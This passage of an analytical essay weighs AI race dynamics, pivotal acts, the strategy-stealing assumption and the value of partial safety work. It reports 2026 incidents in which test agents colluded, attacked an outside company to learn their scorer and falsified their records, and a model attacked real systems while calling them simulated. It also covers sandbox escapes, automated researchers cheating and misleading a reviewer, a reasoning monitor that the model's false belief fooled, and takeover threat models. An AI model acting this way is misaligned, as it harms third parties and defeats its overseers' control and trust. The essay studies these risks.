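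Yudkowsky's threshold is reached when each improvement brings about more than one further improvement, and a doubling of speed does not show whether that is happening now. AI might set off an intelligence explosion by improving software alone, without more chips. One objection is that some new methods work well only in very large training runs, so progress would stall without more hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but guesses that the effect is small. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle it.

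The companies may be slow to notice how far automated research has gone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for risks from automated research.

### How long leads have lasted

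So far no company has kept the others far behind. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei counted three to five American companies at or near the frontier and one in China. OpenAI's new training method put it ahead in 2024. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the industry's best scores began rising faster in April of that year. But by nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic made a similar jump in late 2025, caught up and then took the lead. OpenAI's first-mover advantage lasted between one and two years. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are now some months behind the strongest public ones.

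Followers benefit because matching an existing capability takes less computing power over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the amount needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match one of the leader's models after seven to ten months. At an older estimate of a factor of three a year, it would take about two years. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objected that the high figures depend on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers had used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. The true delay probably lies between these figures. A follower that matches last year's best model is still behind, because the leader has improved in the meantime.

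A lead may now consist largely of better algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capability. He also reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had assumed. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

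This makes leads less secure in one way, because an idea is easier to copy than a data centre. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that developers with modest, unmonitored computing power might soon be able to build dangerous systems. Nesov replied that the figure covers most of Anthropic's models and that the strongest may have used more. But a company can also keep an idea secret more easily than a data centre. Anthropic told METR that it made its redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers.

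Competitors can get around secrecy in several ways, including distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This gives their model some of the stronger model's ability, even if they do not know how its makers achieved it. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so it does not work on a model that a company keeps to itself.

Theft could remove a lead completely. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how a security start-up called Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. If a start-up can do this, a government probably can too. A government that stole an automated AI researcher would get the system that makes the leader fast, as well as the models it has produced so far. In the worked example, the runner-up would speed up on the day of the theft rather than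 three months later.

Leading companies also reach the same discoveries separately. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They added that "American labs are not the only research labs". Neither company has published the exact dates, so outsiders can't tell who was first or by how much. But according to the statement, both found the weaknesses in recent months, which suggests that neither was far ahead of the other.

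However, the same case shows why a close second may not be enough. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Even so, they do not expect to finish moving their own systems to safer cryptography until the first half of 2027, and they had previously planned to take several years. If a hostile system found a weakness it could exploit in days, everyone who needed months to replace their cryptography would be exposed, even if another company found the same weakness a week later. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, D can be so long that L hardly matters.

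Recent history therefore supports Hanson on how quickly methods spread, but almost all of the evidence dates from when people did most of the research. The evidence also comes mostly from public models, and Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that companies have stronger ones in-house. A company that stopped releasing its best models and used them only for research could gain a longer lead than any so far, and its competitors might not know.

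### Control, influence and extinction

When people say that the first powerful AGI decides the outcome, they may mean that it takes control of the world or gives control to its owners. Bostrom and Hanson disagree about whether this would happen. The AGI's lead would have to last long enough for it to act, and rivals would have to be unable to copy or steal what they need in the meantime. Leads of a few months and frequent leaks make this less likely than it seemed in 2008, though if research sped up, even a few months could be enough.

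The claim that the first powerful AGI might decide the outcome may mean only that it shapes later ones. Other developers would copy its design, train their models on its outputs and perhaps use it to do their research. A good method for making it safe might spread with the design, and so might any flaw its makers had missed. Leaks make this more likely, because a design that nobody can copy has little influence on later ones. On this view, a team has good reason to care about the safety of the first AGI even if that AGI never controls anything.

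Or they may mean that the first *unsafe* AGI kills everyone. Legg's retort to Nesov, that somebody else's AGI "kills you just the same", requires only this claim. The unsafe AGI only has to defeat humans and any AIs willing and able to defend them. It doesn't have to be the first powerful AGI or have a lead over the others. Even if Hanson is right that the gains from AI will spread across many companies, one of them could still launch the system that kills everyone. Answering Legg would require showing that other AIs could stop an unsafe AGI, or that it would be much less dangerous than he thought.

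Legg's advice to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI assumes more than his retort does, namely that the first AGI can affect what other teams launch. If it can't, a safe first AGI protects nobody from the second. Yudkowsky compared this situation to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs is bound to turn up eventually. A safe first AGI would then have to keep other teams from launching unsafe ones, perhaps through a pivotal act, meaning one large action that permanently prevents such launches.

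## What a safe first AGI would have to do about later ones

A team that makes the first AGI safe may soon have to deal with several more AGIs. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. If each of those five has an independent 10% chance of launching an AGI that kills everyone, the chance that none does is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. With twenty actors, it falls to about 12%.

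Yudkowsky thinks persuading the other large developers to wait would only postpone the problem. As chips and algorithms improve, groups with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power become able to build an AGI.

### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky concludes that the first team must use its AGI for a pivotal act while few others have AGI. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train and run most AI. An AGI might do this by designing tiny machines that find and destroy the chips. He doesn't recommend this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of the power a team would need to stop everyone else from launching an unsafe AGI. The AGI would have to carry out one enormous task without killing everyone, but it wouldn't have to share every human value.

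Yudkowsky thinks a merely helpful AGI would fail because it would not stop the next project. A sponge is safe, he points out, but building one does not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. An AI that improved public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments online would not stop it either. If some modest act were enough, people could probably do it today without an AGI. Since they can't, the team has to rely on a system that can do things its makers could not work out themselves. Yudkowsky compares this to running a nuclear reactor that melts down unless its safety features keep working. The team also cannot practise an act such as burning all the GPUs, because other people would notice a failed attempt.

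This complicates Legg's advice to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI. A team can often make a system safer by limiting what it does, but a limited system may be unable to stop the second AGI. In that case, the safest first AGI is not the one that gives humanity the best chance. This is close to the counterexample Legg asked Nesov for in 2008.

People might reduce the danger by checking the AGI's plan before it acts. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), argues that checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it in almost every field. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* doubts that this helps enough. People might need months or years to be sure that a new kind of machine attacks only GPUs and not humans or the AGI's off-switch. If the next project is six months behind, the team may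 not have that long.

### Critch's case against planning one

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that if other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes human extinction. But he denies that the first team should therefore plan to shut the others down by force. He uses "force" to mean breaking the norms of private property or public communication, for example by hacking competitors, wrecking their hardware with small robots, flooding the media with campaigns against them, or threatening to do such things.

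Critch expects the plan to do harm years before anyone can carry it out. The team has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and outside institutions will not want to work with the team. As it grows, its members will start to suspect each other of disloyalty. If the team gets a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use the system before competitors can defend themselves, which is a bad frame of mind for deciding whether the system is safe. Meanwhile, competitors learn of the plan from staff who change jobs. These competitors then have reason to fear for their property and even their lives, so they race harder and take more risks.

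He separates whether humanity should be able to shut down a runaway AI from who should hold that power. He would like the world to have non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices that could disable computers in an emergency, but he doesn't want AGI developers to plan to build or use them. Well before it has an AGI, a company could more usefully show its most surprising results to influential outsiders who hadn't believed them possible. Those outsiders could then help regulate the technology.

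One commenter objected that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who favour pivotal acts mostly agree that acting alone is ugly, but they doubt that governments or the United Nations will act. Even if Critch is right about every harm he lists, his proposal might not prevent the next unsafe AGI. The disagreement is largely about whether governments will act on evidence in time. Anthropic and OpenAI did something like what Critch proposes when they told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses their unreleased models had found. But replacing weak cryptography is a far smaller step than shutting down AI projects.

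In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch describes how many institutions might share the work. His example is an "AI immune system", in which states and companies would make the internet much more secure and install pulse devices that disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. No single actor would change the whole world at once, so nobody would have the same reason to panic.

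Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen to talk about burning GPUs to be frank about how scary such measures are. Another commenter wondered what a system based in the United States would do about a rogue AI that seemed to be in China or Russia. Sharing the work does not remove the coercion, but it gives more of the people affected a say in it and makes one team's mistake less likely to affect everyone.

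### Defending the world without shutting anyone down

Christiano thinks the search for one decisive act is misguided. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he argues that aligned AI can lower the risk in several smaller ways, by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using up the "free energy", or easy opportunities, that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. If safe AIs have already fixed the insecure computers and taken the profitable work, a later hostile AI has less to seize.

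Suppose defences stop nine out of ten attacks in the example of five later projects. Each project's chance of killing everyone falls from 10% to 1%, and the chance of surviving all five rises from 59% to 95%, although no single defence is pivotal. A commenter on Critch's first post added deterrence to the list. A safe AI could leave other projects alone but promise to shut down any AI that tries to harm many people. This would break fewer norms than shutting them all down in advance.

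A safe first AGI's ability to stop later unsafe ones depends on defence being roughly as easy as attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* examines whether an AI that does what its owners intend could stop a hostile one that is able to take over. The hostile AI might spend years making itself indispensable before it strikes, or it might attack at once with the weapons and security holes that already exist. The post recommends defending against both with many imperfect layers of protection, such as automated cyberdefence, surveillance for new diseases and monitoring of AI systems, so that one layer catches what another misses.

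The post identifies two serious weaknesses in this plan. The first is that defenders have to obey the law, while a hostile AI can steal money, break into data centres and bribe people. A private company's AI can protect its clients' servers but has few legal options beyond them. A police AI can act only inside its own country and only after a crime, and a military AI that acts abroad may start a war. Nor can safe AIs deny a hostile AI resources by taking every profitable job, since it could still steal them.

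The other weakness is that a hostile AI may need to succeed in only one field, such as biological weapons, to take over, however good the defences are in every other field. The post rates biology as strongly favouring attack at present. It concludes that the overall balance between attack and defence is uncertain, and that humanity might face an existential threat even after somebody has solved alignment, partly because some owners may want their obedient AI to take over.

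Better defensive technology may not be enough by itself. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* criticises "naive defensive acceleration", its term for the idea that the world becomes safe mainly by developing defensive technology faster. It expects such work to do some good, but in fewer cases than enthusiasts think. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic. He thinks attack may be easier than defence, and people may not trust good AGIs with the powers they would need. He sees only extreme remedies, such as forcibly preventing all AGIs, building a massive defence system, or relying on friendly AGIs that people can no longer correct or switch off.

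A pivotal act and a gradual defence have more in common than one would think from the debate about them. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* proposes the term "AI defence system" for either, because nobody yet knows what form would be realistic. In both cases the aligned AI has to be capable enough to take part, so a safe AGI that is too weak to help with defence fails on Christiano's plan too.

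### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano had earlier tried to specify what would have to be true for safe AIs to compete with unsafe ones. His post *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) supposes that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something comparable and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can later use it for whatever they turn out to want.

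The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some symmetric games, an extra move never hurts the player who makes it. The second player in such a game cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy.

If the assumption holds, later unsafe AGIs are a limited problem. Humans whose aligned AIs control 99% of the world's resources can expect to keep about 99% of their influence over the future, leaving about 1% to a hostile AI that controls the rest. Being first would be valuable because it gives a team time to gather resources, and the team would not need to disable its rivals.

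The assumption fails if a single attack can decide the outcome. Suppose the hostile AI with 1% of resources can secretly prepare an attack that has a 50% chance of wiping out its opponents. Its expected share of the future then rises from 1% to about 50%. The humans could copy the strategy and strike first, and with 99% of the resources they would probably win. But they would have to know that the hostile AI exists and is planning an attack, and it has a strong reason to hide both.

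A hostile AI may also have advantages over humans and their AIs. A pandemic or a famine kills people but not software, so the hostile AI can threaten disasters that wouldn't harm it. Making the humans' AIs safe may leave them slower or weaker, a penalty called the safety tax. Humans also have to agree on what they want, while a single AI does not.

Wei Dai debated the assumption with Christiano in the comments, arguing that an AI that defers to its users will respect their mistakes, which a hostile AI can exploit. Christiano answered that users need not give narrow orders such as starting a car company. They could ask the AI to make them money and keep them in control of it, and leave the strategy to the AI. Dai replied that this instruction was much broader than those Christiano had used elsewhere to explain why such an AI would be safe. Christiano said that those passages described only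 a training step, and that the finished AI would be smarter than its overseers. He worried instead that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Dai also described the alternatives if the assumption is false or too hard to make true. People would then have to either gain a large enough lead to prevent unaligned AIs from arising or get the world's governments to prevent this together. The first option is Yudkowsky's pivotal act, and the second is close to what Critch wants.

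### When many people can build an unsafe AGI

In the cases discussed so far, the safe AGI comes first. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Asya Bergal (2020) considers a case in which a very large number of people can build an unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She thinks this is especially likely if safe AGI is much harder to build, if progress depends more on software than on computing power, and if organisations cannot keep their software secret for long. It also becomes more likely if individuals soon have much more computing power and unsafe AGI needs only a simple extension of existing methods.

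A careful team's lead helps only if it is longer than the extra time that safety takes. Suppose safety adds three years to the work, and the nearest followers, who skip that work, are one year behind. They can launch an unsafe AGI two years before the leader has a safe one.

Bergal mentions a related case in which the safe AGI comes first but has no defensive advantage over the unsafe ones that soon follow. The chance of survival then depends heavily on the number of projects. Defences that cut each project's risk to 1% give a 95% chance of surviving five projects, but only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred, and almost no chance of surviving a thousand. A pivotal act would also get harder, because disabling a handful of known laboratories would no longer be enough. This is one reason Yudkowsky's example targets chips rather than companies.

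Some of Bergal's conditions look more plausible now than they did in 2020, because much of the recent progress has come from better algorithms, and open-weight models are not far behind proprietary ones. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which reviews Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts about the race to AGI, argues that if intelligence becomes cheap and widespread, concentrated computing power gives less geopolitical advantage. But it accepts that the very best models are still proprietary, so the world is not yet in Bergal's scenario.

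The scenario also changes what a careful team should do with its lead. Bergal suggests investing in information security and secrecy to keep the number of possible builders small. A team that races ahead and lets its methods leak could enable a thousand others to build an unsafe AGI sooner.

### How a launch looks to everyone else

Even a safe AGI may frighten people who had no part in building it. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that whoever launches one decides to change the world for billions of people who had no say. The post concedes that the same is true of many inventions and that nobody can hold a worldwide referendum on each. An AGI that a company sells as an ordinary product under ordinary laws might cause little more alarm than earlier inventions did.

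An AGI that its owner might use for a pivotal act is different. Christiano points out that the acts Yudkowsky discusses often use a decisive strategic advantage to enforce something fairly limited, such as restricting powerful computers, but that the same advantage would let the laboratory impose a new world order. He thinks existing states would be right to see this power as a threat to their existence. He also thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly governments would respond and how hard it would be to take over the world in secret.

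A simple calculation shows how fear could provoke the launch that the act was meant to prevent. Suppose a rival government can wait and live under the first team's AGI, or launch its own at once. It counts its own success as 1, extinction as 0, and life under the first team as v. If its AGI has a probability p of killing everyone and otherwise succeeds, the rival does better by launching whenever

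p < 1 − v.

A rival that trusts the first team might set v at 0.9 and launch only if it put the risk below 10%. One that expects conquest might set v at 0.3 and accept any risk below 70%. If the rival also suspects that the first AGI is unsafe, v falls further, and the first team may be unable to prove that it is safe. The rival would also have less time for testing, because it has to launch before the first team's AGI is ready. It might instead bomb the first team's data centres, which is less likely to kill everyone but could start a war.

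Speed does not remove this problem, because rivals can react in the months before launch to what they expect. Secrecy might help, but Critch expects departing staff to reveal the plan. A team could raise v by accepting limits on its AGI that outsiders can verify, but it could not honestly accept such limits while preparing to disable those outsiders' projects.

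## Whether partly finished safety work is worth anything

When a rival is about to launch, a careful team will have finished only part of its safety work. The 2008 dispute is about how much that part improves humanity's chance of surviving the launch. On the threshold view, the chance stays near zero until the work is nearly complete, and then climbs steeply. On the graded view, it rises from the start.

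The two shapes follow from different assumptions about how safety measures combine. If an AGI is safe only when twenty separate parts of its design all work, and each works with probability p, the chance of survival is p^20. If the AGI instead has three independent safeguards, each of which works with probability p and is enough to prevent disaster, the chance of survival is 1 − (1 − p)^3.

| Chance that each part works | Survival if all twenty must work | Survival if one of three is enough |
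|---|---|---|
| 20% | almost 0% | 49% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 88% |
| 80% | 1% | 99% |
| 90% | 12% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 82% | almost 100% |

If safety depends on all twenty parts of a system working, a team can raise each part's chance of working from 50% to 80% and still almost certainly die. If any one of three safeguards is enough, the early improvements provide most of the benefit. Yudkowsky and Nesov thought an AGI's goals were like the first case, since leaving out one thing that people value could ruin the result. People who recommend many imperfect layers of protection assume something closer to the second.

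### The key and the lottery ticket

In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, Nesov imagined a team that has discovered the first 100 bits of a 150-bit key. (A bit is a 0 or a 1, and the key works only if all 150 are right.) He saw no point in finding ten more at the last minute, because they are useless without the other forty. His argument mostly holds. Ten more bits would raise the chance of guessing the rest from about one in 10^15 to about one in 10^12, which is a thousand times better but still leaves the team almost certain to fail.

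But Nesov's example depends on allowing only one guess, and so on Yudkowsky's premise that nobody survives a failed attempt. A computer can try 10^12 combinations in a reasonable time, so against an ordinary lock the ten bits would help a great deal. They are also useful to a team that has time to look for the rest. So even on the threshold view, partial work is worthless only if the team has to launch before finishing it.

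In the lottery example, anyone could write down the winning combination in five seconds if they knew it, but they can't expect to guess it. Nesov similarly allowed that a safe design might be very simple, but he thought a team would have to understand the problem to find it.

This is why he distinguished a plan *known* to have a 1% chance of success from a hope that something might work. Suppose a team has narrowed the possible solutions down to a hundred, has equally good evidence for each, and builds one of them. Its 1% estimate comes from what it has learned. A team that goes ahead because nobody has proved that its design will fail has no basis for an estimate, and its real chance could be one in a trillion.

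Nesov drew this distinction in reply to Legg, who had said that he would rather have a machine that would "only probably kill us". The value of precautions depends on how much they improve the odds. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction from 99% to 98% saves 80 million lives on average, while raising the chance of survival by one in a trillion saves less than a hundredth of a life. Legg's argument requires ordinary precautions to reduce the risk by something like one percentage point, but he gave no evidence that they would.

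Another commenter questioned whether the size of the target matters, pointing out that most arrangements of a 747's parts don't fly, but that this isn't very relevant when planning a flight. This is a good objection to the lottery comparison, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Someone replied that an aircraft in flight can still fail in many fatal ways. A team that is good at finding safe designs might therefore still miss a fault, and the threshold view holds as long as a single fault can be fatal.

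### The modern arguments

Today's developers train a model, look for bad behaviour and train the model again to remove it, which is very different from guessing a key. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method will still fail, because developers can correct only the faults that appear while the AI is too weak to do serious harm with them. They compare the problem to computer security, where a program may work perfectly for ordinary users and still be broken by an attacker who searches for a strange input its makers didn't consider. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would search for holes in its restraints in the same way, so closing 99 out of 100 would give little protection.

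In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends the graded view. He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also expects well-made AI to be among the best defences against carelessly made AI. He accepts that the risks will never be zero, but thinks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

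In his September essay, Amodei argued that safety work is useful now but would not have been a few years ago. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them, and compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can examine these faults directly. He believed that one or two extra years of this work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

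Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts more than he argues that "operational excellence" and a moderate amount of caution will make the risks acceptable. He says Amodei has to believe this because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI to set an example. Mowshowitz accepts that careless developers can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for what is coming.

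Amodei has a stake in the conclusion, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't make it wrong. The gap in the argument is the step from "choices affect the risk" to "good choices can make the risk very small". Yudkowsky would accept the first claim, since he thinks a complete solution would save everyone. The second is true only if the choices available to a company in 2026, with competitors close behind it, are good enough to reduce the risk that far.

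### Agents that misbehaved in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research who spent six days at OpenAI.

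The agents seem to have wanted good scores. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated. Wijk and colleagues warn that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis, and that their data missed a small fraction of the activity.

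The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei argued that a more capable group of agents with no worse motives could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. If he is right, the same safety work is worth less as AI becomes more capable, so a team that stops improving its methods becomes less safe. A fault that embarrasses a company this year could be fatal later. Better security may not be enough either, according to researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

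Each of the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed involved agents working alone. The company was most concerned about its model Claude Mythos 5, which attacked real systems while repeatedly writing that they were simulated. When researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model's output described more possible harm, but it mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe.

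Something similar happened when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the same model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

Anthropic also checked whether its newer safeguards would have caught its own incidents. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did well, but those that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning persuaded them that the model's environment was simulated. The calculation with three safeguards assumes that they fail independently, but here the same false conclusion would have defeated both the model's restraint and the monitor reading its reasoning.

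### How much safety work has improved behaviour

In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company could not find a single cause of the original fault, but it found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the biased reasoning behind it. This is fairly direct evidence that more safety work improves behaviour.

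Another test shows a larger improvement. Developers usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks the agents can reach. Anthropic weakened one to see what its models would do. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%.

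The size of the improvement depends on what counts as misbehaviour. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which agents do routine tasks in a weakened sandbox, with something outside it that would help them finish. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they go on to do something misaligned far less often than earlier models. Simple measures taken when the model is in use, such as telling it about the sandbox and its rules, cut how often models reach outside by up to 96%.

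A fall from 39% to 3.1% is very good if each violation does limited harm, but less reassuring if a single violation could be fatal. At 39%, an agent is about 95% likely to commit at least one violation after six such opportunities. At 3.1%, it takes about a hundred opportunities to reach the same likelihood. This assumes the opportunities are independent and equally tempting, though the test's scenarios are more tempting than most ordinary work. Companies run agents far more than a hundred times, so the same improvement can look large on the graded view and small on the threshold view.

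AI may also make safety work faster. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the results and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

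The agents made progress on all ten. The best-scoring methods also improved behaviour on tests the agents had never seen, and selected methods still helped when the researchers applied them to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the progress was partial. In two of the sycophancy runs, for example, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they tried about 150 methods per problem and only their best counted. Each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it worked.

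In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours retraining an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, and raised its alignment score to 65%. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. If this keeps working, each generation of AI could help make the next one safe, as people who hold the graded view hope.

The main limitation is that every problem in the study already had a test. Agents cannot improve a score for a fault that nobody has noticed, and faults that appear only over days of work take much longer to measure. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability. They also caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. In eight of these attempts, an agent tried to mislead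 the program that reviewed its plans.

### Models that suspect a test

A model might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figures for three other recent models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says almost nothing about how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

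It is not obvious whether suspecting a test makes a model behave better or worse. A suspicious model may behave better to make a good impression. But Mythos 5 did real harm while claiming to be in a simulation, so the belief that nothing is real can also accompany worse behaviour. Growing suspicion seems unlikely to explain the whole fall in sandbox violations. Claude Opus 5.5 showed suspicion in 36% of its audit transcripts, compared with 43% for Mythos 5.2, yet its violation rate was almost the same, at 3.3%. This compares only two models on two separate measures, and a proper answer would require an experiment that changes only how suspicious a model is.

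Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" because of the year's incidents. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from the latest model is low, but thinks such ratings ultimately depend on "vibes", since no fixed rule turns the test results into a level of risk.

### From present models to the first powerful AGI

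Nobody has tested an AGI that could win a conflict with humanity. The experiments of 2026 measure how often weaker systems misbehave, while the curves in the 2008 dispute concern whether people survive a much stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept every improvement these experiments show and still expect the methods to fail on that stronger system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a milder version of this worry as a limitation, that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

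The two views imply different things about the next few generations of models. If the graded view is right, methods that work on one generation should mostly keep working on the next, as they did when Chen and colleagues moved to larger models. If a threshold lies ahead, stronger models might show faults that earlier tests did not predict. Mythos 5 is a small example, because it behaved worse than Anthropic's other models on the relevant tests and the company found out only after the incidents. But its successors improved within months, though even a long run of successes would not rule out a threshold further ahead.

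A team that cannot tell which view is right should still give partial work some value. Suppose it is 80% confident in the threshold view, on which half-finished safety work gives no chance of survival, and 20% confident in the graded view, on which that work raises the chance from 5% to 40%. Averaged over both views, the work raises the chance of survival from 1% to 8%. Nesov would need to be almost certain of the threshold view to call the work worthless.

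The calculation leaves out how partial success affects the people who achieve it. A team that has watched violations fall from 39% to 3.1% may feel ready to launch, even though it would have waited without that result. If the threshold view is right and the team had time to finish, the half-finished work could do harm by making a fatal launch look reasonable.

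## When a careful team should stop researching and build

If partly finished safety work can save lives, a team with rivals needs a way to decide when it has done enough. In the 2008 thread, the commenter Yvain pointed out that an AI coded that day with Yudkowsky's incomplete theory of Friendliness would already be more likely to be Friendly than one built by a competitor who had never considered the matter. So Yudkowsky had reason to continue his research only as long as he was confident he could still win the race. Yvain asked him for "the minimum necessary amount of Friendliness research", after which building at full speed has a better expected result than learning more.

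If reckless people waste as much time as Yudkowsky expected, a careful team has time for more research, but he did not say how much, so the team still doesn't know when to stop.

### A model of the choice

Let q be the chance that the careful team launches first, s the chance that its AGI is safe, and r the chance that a rival's AGI is safe. Suppose that somebody will certainly launch, and that the first launch decides what happens to everyone. The chance of a good outcome is then

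W = qs + (1 − q)r.

Research raises s but lowers q, because it gives rivals time. Building also takes time, so even a team that starts now may not be first. The numbers below are made up and keep r at 5%.

| When the team starts to build | q | s | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| After one year | 30% | 50% | 18.5% |
| After two years | 10% | 70% | 11.5% |
| Never | 0% | – | 5% |

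The team does best to wait one year, even though this halves its chance of winning. Another year of research is worth it as long as

(new q) × (gain in s) > (loss in q) × (old s − r).

The left side is what the team gains if it still wins, and the right side is what humanity loses if a rival overtakes the team in the meantime and launches something less safe. In the first year the gain is 0.3 × 30, or 9 percentage points, and the loss is 0.3 × 15, or 4.5 points. In the second year the gain is only 2 points and the loss is 9. The loss grows partly because the research has worked, since humanity loses more when the team that comes second has a fairly safe design.

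Yvain's advice to keep researching until the last moment the team is confident of winning suits a team with a long lead. As long as more research doesn't reduce that team's chance of winning, the right side is zero and the team should continue. The example shows that researching somewhat longer than that may be worth a real risk of losing.

### The same choice on the threshold view

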